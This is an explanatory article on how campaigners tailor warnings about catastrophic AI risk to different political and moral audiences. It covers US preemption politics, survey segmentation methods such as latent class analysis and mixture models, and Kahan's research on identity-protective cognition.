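# Audience segmentation and tailoring AI risk messages to political and moral worldviews

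## What it means to tailor a warning about AI

Some researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies believe that advanced AI could cause mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. These dangers are usually called catastrophic AI risks. People who want the public to take them seriously have to explain them to listeners who differ in politics, religion and moral outlook, and many now tailor their warnings, which means they give different audiences different versions of a message with the same aim.

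Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and nobody yet has a reliable way to make sure that a trained system will do what its makers intend, especially once it is more capable than the people checking it. Much of the public argument is therefore about "superintelligence", which Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) defines as AI that outperforms the best human minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die soon afterwards. Others who worry about AI put the odds much lower, or fear people misusing AI more than AI escaping control.

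Until recently, few of the people warning about AI addressed the public. For about a decade, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions. The campaign group ControlAI now pays online video makers to carry its warning. According to the Inquirer, all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, collects signatures for a ban on superintelligence research. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has taken up the subject, as has Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for safeguards.

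People who argue against a single wording often combine two complaints. The first is that the standard warning fails with nearly everybody. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by campaigners, says this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with information unconnected to their own lives. The paper recommends talking about nearer harms, such as those to jobs and children, but that message could go to everyone. Only the second complaint, that listeners differ, is an argument for tailoring. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser and Trump ally who chairs the campaign group Humans First, said of left and right that "our lexicon is different".

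Evidence that the standard warning about AI works poorly can be mistaken for evidence that different groups need different warnings. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in an online publication about AI, cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group put existential risk last among its concerns about AI. The result counts against the standard warning, but it doesn't support writing separate warnings for separate groups, since the groups agreed on this point. The article also quotes the commentator Anton Leicht, who is sceptical of the turn to the public and fears that a movement which takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction.

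### Audience, frame, messenger and policy

Tailoring can involve four choices, which commentators tend to treat as one. The speaker may choose an audience to address, a frame (the values, harms and actors to emphasise), a messenger (the person or organisation that delivers the warning) and a policy to call for.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, varies three of these and keeps the fourth the same. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group has ties to one political action committee (a fund that spends money on elections) for Republicans and another for Democrats. The Republican committee is called Defending Our Values and the Democratic one Jobs and Democracy, so the names themselves frame the message. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, runs the Republican committee.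 Both committees have the same stated purpose of electing people who will legislate safeguards.

A frame can also change while everything else stays put. Take one request, that companies should not build AI they cannot control, and write it for five readers (the sentences are invented):

- For a conservative: "Our grandparents left us families, towns and a country worth keeping, and no company has the right to stake them on an AI it cannot control."
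- For a progressive: "A few billionaires would take the profits while the rest of us carried the danger, so no company should build an AI it cannot control."
- For a believer in free markets: "Nobody may gamble with other people's lives and property without their consent, and a company that builds an AI it cannot control does just that."
- For a religious reader: "God gave human beings the care of the earth, and no company should hand it over to an AI it cannot control."
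- For a reader concerned with security: "An AI that its own makers cannot control endangers the nation no matter who owns it, so no company should build one."

All five contain the same prohibition and rest on the same factual claim, but they differ in what is threatened and who is to blame. The progressive version has a villain, which the security version hardly needs. The security version is also the easiest to spoil, because adding "before China does" makes building faster the natural conclusion. The industry's side already argues this way. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that the spokesman for the industry's main election fund asks whether Americans would rather have China or the United States in control of the transition to AI. Reframing a warning can therefore change the policy it supports, even when the speaker meant to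 change only the wording.

Keeping the four apart matters for interpreting experiments. If a retired general delivers the conservative sentence to Republicans and their support rises, the cause may be the wording or the general. It also matters for honesty, because a speaker can defend giving two audiences different reasons for the same policy in front of either one, but can't do the same after promising them different policies.

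Real campaigns seldom change only one thing at a time. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and launched in March 2026 with a left "coalition" and a right one. A month later, as Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) recounts, it became a group for "grassroots conservatives" (a new audience) under Kremer (a new messenger), who attacked the "Big Tech billionaires" who had thrown Trump off their platforms (a new frame). In May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Jordan Schachtel, a critic on the right, saw all this as marketing and wrote that "you can change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of an authentic movement. The group's demands also changed somewhat, however, so his comparison doesn't fully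 fit, though it is a fair description of reframing that leaves the content alone. By July, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the group was staging protests to stop data centres, a different demand from having models inspected.

### Where the practice comes from

Schachtel's comparison with a product has some history. Companies have long divided buyers into groups and advertised to each group separately, and public-health campaigners borrowed the method. *ACCISS study rationale and design*, a plan for a trial on cervical cancer screening, describes health "targeting" as a market segmentation approach. Segmentation here means dividing a population into groups whose members answer a set of questions similarly. Health researchers later distinguished "targeted" messages, which are for a subgroup, from "tailored" ones, which fit a single person,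 as *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* explains. By that standard, nearly everything AI campaigners do is targeting, but the looser use of "tailoring" is common and does little harm.

Tailoring has a weaker record in health communication than its popularity suggests. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* finds that people read tailored material more thoroughly and discuss it more often, and that it may work better than ordinary promotion. Results are less favorable in trials that compare tailored messages with generic ones. *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation*, a review of work in poorer countries, describes a Zambian trial of text messages promoting male circumcision. Some men received texts matched to how strongly they already intended to have the operation, some received generic texts,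 and a control group received neither. The three groups did not differ. An Iranian trial of the same design, with diabetes patients, also found no difference. The review adds that very few studies measure what tailoring adds, though many assume it has a benefit.

Climate campaigners took up segmentation next. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011), the most influential example, sorted American adults into six audiences. Much the same reasoning was later applied to AI. People who doubt the problem may need a message with different content, delivered through a different channel, than people who are already alarmed by it.

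### The American factions

Most of the evidence about AI opinion comes from the United States. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 189 opinion surveys, the overwhelming majority of which aimed to measure the views of American adults as a whole. The database holds only questions in English, which must exaggerate the imbalance. But the paper also warns against applying results to other countries, partly because people in India and China are often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons. A frame that works on an American conservative may have no counterpart in a country where conservatives trust the state or where religion has little to do with party.

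American politics also has divisions on AI that "left" and "right" do not capture. The "tech right" consists of investors and founders close to the Trump administration who want few rules, the best known being the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. Sacks and Krishnan advised the president, and Transformer takes their recent retreat from those roles as a sign that the group's influence is waning. The populist right, which includes Kremer and Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, distrusts large technology companies and elites in general. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies spoke for much of this camp when he told Weigel that Trump's main adviser on AI represented Big Tech, whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

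Free-market conservatives and libertarians often agree with the tech right, though their position comes from a general suspicion of regulation rather than a stake in the industry. For example, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favours a "light-touch" law.

Among Democrats, anti-corporate progressives such as Bernie Sanders treat AI as another case of billionaires escaping democratic control. Pro-industry Democrats are harder to characterize because they are more visible in campaign finance than in speeches. Josh Vlasto, the spokesman who asked the question about China, once advised Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In Utah, Deseret News (2026) found that the pro-industry committee Think Big spent $450,000 to help the Democrat Ben McAdams, while Stewart's committee spent nearly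 $880,000 on ads for a Republican. This spending shows that neither side of the AI dispute has settled on one party, though it does not prove that the candidates agree with their donors.

### The fight over preemption

These factions have clashed most openly over preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so removing the state laws would eliminate most of the binding rules.

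In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Sacks and other White House technology advisers supported it, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Its opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

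The opponents had different reasons. Blackburn had argued from children's safety and privacy. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with her, argued from consumer protection. When the ban came back that autumn, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected, citing states' rights. So people can arrive at the same vote for different reasons, and no campaign had to write those reasons for them. However, the laws that Cantwell named in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* dealt with robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, so the 99 votes should not be counted as votes about catastrophe.

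After Congress again failed to pass a ban on state AI laws in late 2025, Trump issued an executive order on December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them. It also called for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety. The order itself strikes down no state law, leaving that to the courts and Congress, so Sanders and Schneier (2026) overstate its effect when they write in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that it "neutered" the states. They argue more persuasively that by siding with the industry, Trump opened a gap between himself and the populists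 in his own party.

The dispute then moved into elections. Leading the Future, the fund Vlasto speaks for, opposed candidates who wanted state AI rules, while Anthropic cited Public First Action's resistance to federal efforts to freeze state laws as its reason for giving the group $20 million. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill. The attack seemed at first to help him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported.

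Meanwhile the terms of the argument changed. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released in June 2026. It would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and, in return, bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that went further on both counts and would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. Neither draft had become law when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state rules to remain after the election.

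In July 2025 a campaigner could urge conservatives to defend their states' rights and progressives to restrain AI companies, and both groups would want the same vote. Under the 2026 drafts, a conservative persuaded by the states' rights message would have reason to oppose a federal rule on catastrophic risk.

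## How surveys divide the public into segments

The factions in the fight over preemption are easy to identify because their members give speeches and sign letters, but most people do neither. To find out which members of the public think alike, researchers ask a few thousand people the same questions and use a statistical procedure to look for groups with similar answers. They don't have to decide beforehand that worried conservatives, for instance, form a group, but they do choose the questions, the procedure and how many groups to keep, and those choices affect the result a good deal.

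Most of this work is modelled on the climate study by Maibach and colleagues, widely known as *Global Warming's Six Americas*. In autumn 2008 they asked 2,164 American adults about their beliefs, behaviour, policy preferences and involvement with the issue. The six segments each made up between 7% and 33% of the population and formed a continuum from the Alarmed through the Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged and Doubtful to the Dismissive. Campaigners can tell roughly from each name how to begin a conversation, which probably explains much of the scheme's success.

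### Choosing the questions

A survey can group people only by what it asks them. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) segmented a nationally representative sample of 2,700 Americans by the risks and benefits they saw in AI. Bao (2022) lists the survey items in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents in 2020 rated the likelihood of ten possible effects of AI from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Five were benefits, such as a stronger economy and better health, and five were harms, such as lost jobs and giving "some people too much power".

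In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed an August 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation. They are civil engineers and mainly wanted to know how attitudes to AI relate to worries about road safety. They had usable answers from 5,255 people to nine questions about AI. Six asked how concerned people were about a particular harm: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. The other three covered general excitement or concern, trust in AI for important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

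None of these nineteen items mentions extinction or losing control of AI. Rafe and colleagues' most worried class, Extreme Alarm, consists of people who are extremely concerned about fakes, privacy and jobs, but a campaigner could easily mistake its size for the number of Americans who fear a catastrophe.

A Swedish survey comes closer to covering catastrophic risk. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes in 2024 whether AI would lead to various large changes, and grouped them by five yes-or-no answers. Four were about mass unemployment, damage to democracy, better living standards and medical breakthroughs. The fifth was about superintelligent machines beyond human control, which 33.9% of respondents expected.

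Campaigners have also segmented the public. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains that respondents placed a slider between the statements in each of fifteen opposed pairs, which the researchers had designed to be polarising. The *California AI Compass*, by the research firm Diffusion with the advocacy group TechEquity and two polling and strategy firms, grouped 1,400 Californians surveyed in spring 2025 by their values, worldview and emotional response as well as their opinions about AI.

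### Latent class analysis

Maibach, Bao, Rafe and Fors Connolly all used latent class analysis, a method that infers unobserved groups from patterns of survey answers. The method treats the population as a mixture of a few classes. Each class makes up some share of the population, and its members have a certain probability of giving each possible answer to each question. Researchers estimate these shares and probabilities from the answers alone.

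Suppose (the numbers are invented) that there are two classes and two questions. Class A is 60% of people. Its members say yes to "AI could escape human control" with probability 0.8 and to "AI will help me at work" with probability 0.3. Class B is the other 40%, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. A respondent says yes to the first question and no to the second. The proportion of the population that is in class A and gives those answers is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336, where the 0.7 is the chance that a member of A says no about work. For class B it is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036. So 0.372 of the population answers this way, and the respondent belongs to A with probability 0.336/0.372, or about 0.90. The same arithmetic covers the other three patterns:

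| Could escape control? | Will help me at work? | In A and answers so | In B and answers so | Everyone who answers so | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.336 | 0.036 | 0.372 | 0.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.144 | 0.084 | 0.228 | 0.63 |
| No | No | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | 0.036 | 0.196 | 0.232 | 0.16 |

In general, for any number of classes and questions,

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ P(answer to question j | class k),

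where πₖ is the share of class k. Multiplying the probabilities together is legitimate only under an assumption that statisticians call local independence: within a class, a person's answer to one question gives no further information about the answer to another. If members of A who fear losing control were also less hopeful about work than other members of A, the figure of 0.336 would be wrong.

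In a real survey, researchers don't know the shares and probabilities beforehand, so the computer starts from a guess. It works out each respondent's probability of belonging to each class, as in the table, then re-estimates the shares and answer probabilities as though each respondent were split between the classes in those proportions. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. The procedure can settle on a poor solution, so researchers run it from many random starting points (Rafe and colleagues used 500). They also need more than two questions. The example has five unknowns (one share and four answer probabilities), but two yes-or-no questions provide only three independent facts about the population, so many different pairs of classes would fit the data equally well.

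### Mixture models and the number of groups

Seismic's sliders recorded positions on a scale instead of a few fixed answers, so its researchers used a different method, principal component analysis. They first rescaled every slider to have the same average and spread, so that questions with widely scattered answers wouldn't dominate the rest. They then replaced the original questions with weighted sums of them. The first sum captures as much of the variation between people as any single sum can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In Seismic's data, the first three sums accounted for 49% of the variation. The technique keeps five near-duplicate questions from counting five times, but it can't make up for a subject that the questionnaire left out.

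Each respondent is now a point in a space whose axes are the components. A Gaussian mixture model describes the points as overlapping clouds, each with its own share of the points, centre, width and tilt. It works like latent class analysis, but with a bell-shaped density in place of the answer probabilities, and the computer fits it by the same two alternating steps. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses this model rather than k-means, a simpler method that assigns each point to the nearest centre, because clouds of different shapes and sizes can pick out small groups that k-means tends to merge.

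Both methods need to be told how many groups to look for. Researchers usually fit several versions and compare them by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

Here L is the likelihood (the probability of people's answers under the fitted model), p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better. Extra groups improve the fit, which reduces the first term, but they also add quantities to estimate, which increases the second.

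The figures that Rafe and colleagues report show how this criterion works and why it may not settle how many classes to use. Moving from four classes to five added 31 quantities to estimate. With 5,255 respondents, each added a penalty of about 8.6 points, or roughly 266 in total. The fit term improved by 950, so the five-class model scored nearly 700 points better overall. The score improved again with six classes and with seven, the largest number the researchers tested. They reasonably kept four, though the criterion favored seven, because the improvements had become much smaller after the fourth class and the five-class version included a class with only 1.5% of the sample, too small to describe reliably.

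In Sweden, the criterion favoured three classes, and a related criterion with a lighter penalty favoured four. Fors Connolly and colleagues chose three because other tests of fit supported that number and three classes were easier to interpret. Seismic's researchers chose twenty classes, the number the criterion favoured in their data.

### Forced assignment and naming

Either method gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. In practice, researchers generally assign everyone to their most probable group, which hides the uncertainty. In the invented example, someone with a 0.90 probability of belonging to A and someone with a 0.63 probability are both labelled "A" and get A's leaflet. People who answer no twice are equally likely to belong to either group.

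The damage can be hard to spot because the groups can still come out the right size. Suppose the researcher puts the toss-ups in B. Group A then has 60% of the population and group B has 40%, which are the correct shares. Yet a fifth of the people in group A really belong to B, and three tenths of those in group B really belong to A. If 80% of the true A and 40% of the true B favoured a treaty on AI, and only class affected their view, the researcher would find 72% and 52%, a gap of 20 points instead of 40.

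Actual surveys have more questions and classify people more accurately. Rafe and colleagues estimate that they placed people correctly about 89% of the time on average, and 86% of the time for their largest class. These error rates let them correct their comparisons of the classes on road safety. They describe no such correction when they relate the classes to party and sex, so those links may be slightly stronger than they appear. Fors Connolly and colleagues also assigned each Swede to the most likely class before looking at education and gender.

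Finally, researchers have to name the groups, and the same name can mean different things in different studies. The Moderate Skeptics of Rafe and colleagues mostly answered "somewhat concerned" for all six harms. The Swedish "skeptics" doubted that AI would do much at all, good or bad. None expected better living standards, and under 8% expected mass unemployment. Among California's Pragmatic Skeptics, 75% are more concerned than excited. Bao and colleagues use "ambivalent" for people who see both high risks and high benefits. In the Pew data, researchers gave that label to the least worried and most excited class because its members' answers were so scattered. Seismic also seems to have renamed one of its groups between July and November 2025, from Globalist Guardians to World Guardians, which removed a word that many on the American right use as an insult.

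### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Respondents | Basis of the groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 2,700 Americans, 2020 | Ten risks and benefits of AI | Negative 33.3%, ambivalent 28.5%, tepid 24.0%, ambiguous 7.5%, indifferent 6.6% |
| Rafe and colleagues | 5,255 Americans, 2024 | Six harms, plus excitement, trust and regulation | Concerned Pragmatists 42.8%, Extreme Alarm 29.1%, Moderate Skeptics 17.5%, AI Ambivalent 10.6% |
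| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 1,026 Swedes, 2024 | Five expected effects of AI | Optimists 46.7%, ambivalents 42.2%, skeptics 11.2% |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | About 10,000 people in five countries, 2025 | Fifteen sliders on AI and society | Twenty, of which five were singled out |
| *California AI Compass* | 1,400 Californians, 2025 | Values, emotions and views of AI | Cautiously Disengaged 30%, Hopeful Regulators 23%, Alarmed Populists 19%, Market Optimists 14%, Pragmatic Skeptics 14% |

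Some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. Bao and colleagues asked about benefits as often as harms, so they could find people who expect a lot of both. The Pew questions are mostly about harms, and they mostly separate people by how worried they are. Opinion may also have changed between 2020 and 2024, since ChatGPT came out in between, but the questions are too different to tell how much of the disagreement is due to time.

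The four classes that Rafe and colleagues identify look much like points on a single scale from low to high concern, though the researchers maintain that they differ in kind. The typical answer to the six harm questions is "somewhat concerned" in one class, "very concerned" in the next and "extremely concerned" in the third. Distrust of AI rises in the same order, from 46% to 68% to 79%, and so does the belief that regulation hasn't gone far enough. The fourth class ranks below these three. Local independence also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, mainly among those that shared an answer format. The researchers regard this as a known and harmless feature of such surveys, but it could also mean that the classes partly separate people who tend to choose the ends of a scale from people who avoid them.

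If opinion varies along a continuum, researchers can divide it into almost any number of groups. A large sample will then justify more groups under the information criterion, and researchers can learn little about the public from the number of groups. The Six Americas also formed a continuum. The scheme can still be useful, as age brackets are, but it would be too strong to conclude that "there are four kinds of American".

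Seismic's twenty groups are small, averaging 500 of the 10,000 respondents, or about 100 per country. A percentage based on 100 people is uncertain by up to ten points either way. The researchers also gave the five countries equal weight, although the United States has several times the population of any of the others. The two groups they describe at length do differ in more than their level of worry. The Tech-Positive Urbanites, whom they put at 20.2 million people across the five countries, are keen users of AI who fear for their white-collar jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. The World Guardians, whom the researchers put at 31.2 million, are older, richer and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation.

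### Party and worldview

In the Pew data, party hardly predicts which segment a person belongs to, so it is little help to a campaigner who wants one message for Republicans and another for Democrats. Rafe and colleagues compared each class with the largest one, the Concerned Pragmatists, holding other characteristics constant. Republicans' odds of being in Extreme Alarm rather than the Concerned Pragmatists were 1.2 times those of Democrats. If 40 of every 100 Democrats in the two classes combined were in Extreme Alarm, about 44 of every 100 comparable Republicans would be. The odds also fell by a tenth for each step from liberal towards conservative on a five-point ideology scale. A conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat are two steps apart, so the effects of party and ideology almost cancel (1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.97).

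Sex mattered more than party in predicting who was in the least worried class, with men having about twice the odds of women of being in it. Independents had about twice the odds of Democrats of being Moderate Skeptics. But all the demographic and political characteristics together predicted class membership poorly, scoring 0.025 on a standard measure where zero means no predictive value. When the researchers fitted the model separately to Republicans and Democrats, they found broadly similar classes within each party, though the weakest match fell short of their own threshold for similarity.

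The Californian segments differ more clearly by party than Pew's do. Market Optimists are the only group that leans Republican, Pragmatic Skeptics are the most Democratic, and Alarmed Populists are "solid Democrats". Even so, 48% of Market Optimists prefer strong laws to trusting companies. The most likely reason for the difference from Pew is that Diffusion's segments draw on people's wider values, including their attitudes to business and government, on which the American parties have long disagreed. Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators are similar in age, sex and employment, and both are excited about AI, but they disagree about whether the state should regulate it. The same firm's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, found views broadly consistent across demographic groups.

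Some researchers have tested the link with worldview more directly by grouping people without using their opinions of AI, then comparing those opinions across the groups. *Conditional Values* (2026) bases its profiles on general values. One profile consists of secular, cosmopolitan liberals and another of "boundary-defensive localists", who are hostile to immigrants and to other races and religions. The two differ sharply in values, yet among those who gave a view, 54.1% of the first and 51.1% of the second were favourable to AI. A second secular and liberal profile, more individualist and less trusting of institutions, was 62.2% favourable. In Latin America, *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) formed four classes from demographics, economic outlook, political attitudes and trust in institutions. In 2023, the share who strongly agreed with the survey's statement of fear about AI ranged only from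 15% to 17% across the classes. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to be useful to a campaigner.

Climate is probably a poor guide to how the public divides on AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on an American panel from 2023 to 2025, found views of AI scientists more negative than views of climate scientists but less politicised. The Pew survey predates the preemption fight, though, so party may predict opinion on AI better now than it did in August 2024. Weak links between worldview and opinion don't rule out tailoring, because two people who are equally worried about AI can still respond to different reasons for acting on it. But the results are evidence against inferring how worried someone is from how they vote.

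### Whether the groups would reappear

A segmentation is of little use to a campaign if next year's survey produces different groups. Rafe and colleagues ran all their checks on the same 2024 survey. Repeated random starts led to the same solution, which shows that it was the best fit to those answers. They also refitted the model nine times, each time leaving out one question, and always found four classes. No class gained or lost more than 8.5 percentage points, which was within their limit of ten, but that limit is generous when one class holds only 10.6% of the public.

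The climate segments have the best record. Researchers in Australia applied latent class analysis to questions from the American study and found six matching segments, according to *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments*. Using the same questions must have made a match more likely. Yale researchers have since published a four-question tool that sorts new respondents into the six existing segments. It is convenient for tracking the segments' sizes, but because it always returns the same six, it can't show whether the public now divides in some other way. Finding that out requires a new analysis, like the one in *Increasing belief but issue fatigue*, which compared the segments in Australian surveys from 2011 and 2016.

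The Australian vaccine study also found that climate sceptics can be vaccine enthusiasts, so segments built for one issue may not work for another. AI campaigners would be unwise to assume that the climate Alarmed are their audience. Some evidence suggests that segments may carry over between issues. People in the Extreme Alarm class also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious than the other classes did, which Rafe and colleagues attribute to underlying cultural worldviews. But a habit of choosing extreme answers would produce the same pattern.

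For AI, the closest thing to a repeat is a survey in which Bao gave the ten risk and benefit items to American AI researchers in 2022. Two items, on reducing bias in decisions and on changing what it means to be human, no longer fit clearly with either the risks or the benefits, and Bao had to drop them before looking for groups. The researchers saw about as much risk as the public had in 2020 and considerably more benefit. Surveying a different population is a harsher test than surveying a second sample of the public, but the results show that even the questions may mean different things to different groups.

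### Worried and persuadable segments

Segmentation reports tend to end by recommending whom to address, and they most often go beyond their data in these recommendations. Diffusion calls the Pragmatic Skeptics and Alarmed Populists "concerned and persuadable". But 81% of the first group and 82% of the second already want strong laws on AI, while 9% and 6% would trust the companies, so there is hardly anyone left to persuade on that question. People in these groups might be persuaded to vote or write to a legislator because of AI, but showing that would require different evidence.

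Worry can also make people receptive to the other side. Alarmed Populists rated the industry's message at 72%, and Diffusion's explanation is that they respond to anyone who takes their concerns seriously. When the survey asked how important it was for America to advance AI, those who thought it unimportant outnumbered the rest of this group by 39 points. Adding the words "before China does" moved the balance to two points in favour. The segment that Diffusion describes as moving towards regulation during the survey is the Cautiously Disengaged, but it advises campaigners to leave them until later because they seldom act on politics.

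Seismic Foundation's press release *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes its five groups as "primed for civic action" and as places where opinion is "tinder-dry". The researchers picked these five out of twenty because their members reported more concern about AI, or more exposure to it at work, along with a greater readiness to take civic action. Their concern and readiness to act therefore reflect how the groups were selected, and don't show how they would respond to any message. Seismic's later message test reported results by age, sex, vote and other characteristics, but not for the five groups.

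About 94% of the Extreme Alarm class were already extremely concerned about impersonation and the misuse of personal data, so a warning about either could hardly raise their concern. The Concerned Pragmatists could become more concerned, but that does not show that a message would have this effect. To find out, a researcher has to show the message to a random half of each segment and compare their answers with those of the other half. This comparison measures the treatment effect, which is the change that the message causes.

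## Group identity and the judgment of risk

Two segments may respond differently to the same warning because believing it would have different social consequences for their members. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls the mechanism identity-protective cognition, which means that people judge evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. If he is right, people can fully understand a warning about AI and still reject it, and explaining it more clearly won't help.

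In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) start the theory from what individuals stand to lose by holding an opinion. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so a mistaken opinion does that citizen no harm, but an opinion that offends the people around them can damage their relationships, their reputation and sometimes their career. It therefore makes sense for each person to believe what their community believes, even though a country where everyone does this will be slow to deal with real dangers. That community is seldom a political party. On the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by ideology and treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the ties they do care about.

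### From worldview to perceived danger

Kahan built on the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed in 1982. They argued that people focus on some dangers and ignore others in ways that support their preferred form of society. The theory describes societies by "grid," how far rank and rules fix what a person may do, and "group," how tightly a community binds its members. Hierarchists live with firm rank and rules in a close community, individualists with little of either, egalitarians with a close community but little rank, and fatalists with firm rules but little community.

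Kahan turned the two dimensions into survey scales. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, sex, wealth or power. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism. Individualists think people should look after their own well-being without society's help or interference, while communitarians think society should have more responsibility for people's well-being and more say in it.

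Worldviews affect which risks people perceive because a claim that something is dangerous usually implies that somebody caused the danger and should be stopped. If factories are overheating the planet, governments have a reason to restrict commerce. Hierarchical individualists admire commerce, so they have a motive to look for flaws in the evidence. Egalitarians have less to lose from such restrictions. Kahan told Science News, in *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, that they tend to be "morally ambivalent towards markets", which they blame for social disparities. Kahan and colleagues report that most disputes over environmental and technological risks are between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. The former lean Republican and the latter Democratic, but people with strong worldviews of either kind are often not very partisan.

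A warning that AI companies endanger everyone and that government must restrain them has the same structure as the warning about factories. On this theory, it should appeal to egalitarian communitarians and irritate hierarchical individualists.

### Science literacy and the gun-control table

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. They measured respondents' scientific knowledge, skill with numbers and worldviews, and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. Cultural groups disagreed more at higher levels of knowledge, and the most knowledgeable respondents were not the most concerned. These results are evidence against a simpler explanation for public disagreement about risk, that many people don't understand the science. If that were the cause, the groups should have disagreed less as knowledge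 rose.

A survey can't show why this happens. Knowledgeable people may simply have read more of what their own side publishes. The 2017 paper therefore reports an experiment, run in spring 2013, in which 1,111 American adults had to interpret data they had never seen. Each person saw one of four versions of a small table. Two versions described patients who had or hadn't used a new skin cream, and two described cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the numbers for a gun-control version:

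| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

In these invented data, crime increased in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84% of the cities without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. Most people don't work out the percentages. They notice that 223 is much larger than 107, or than the 75 cities with gun control where crime fell, and conclude that gun control increases crime. Swapping the column headings reverses both the correct answer and the common wrong one. This let the researchers vary whether the correct answer supported or contradicted the participants' politics, on both political sides.

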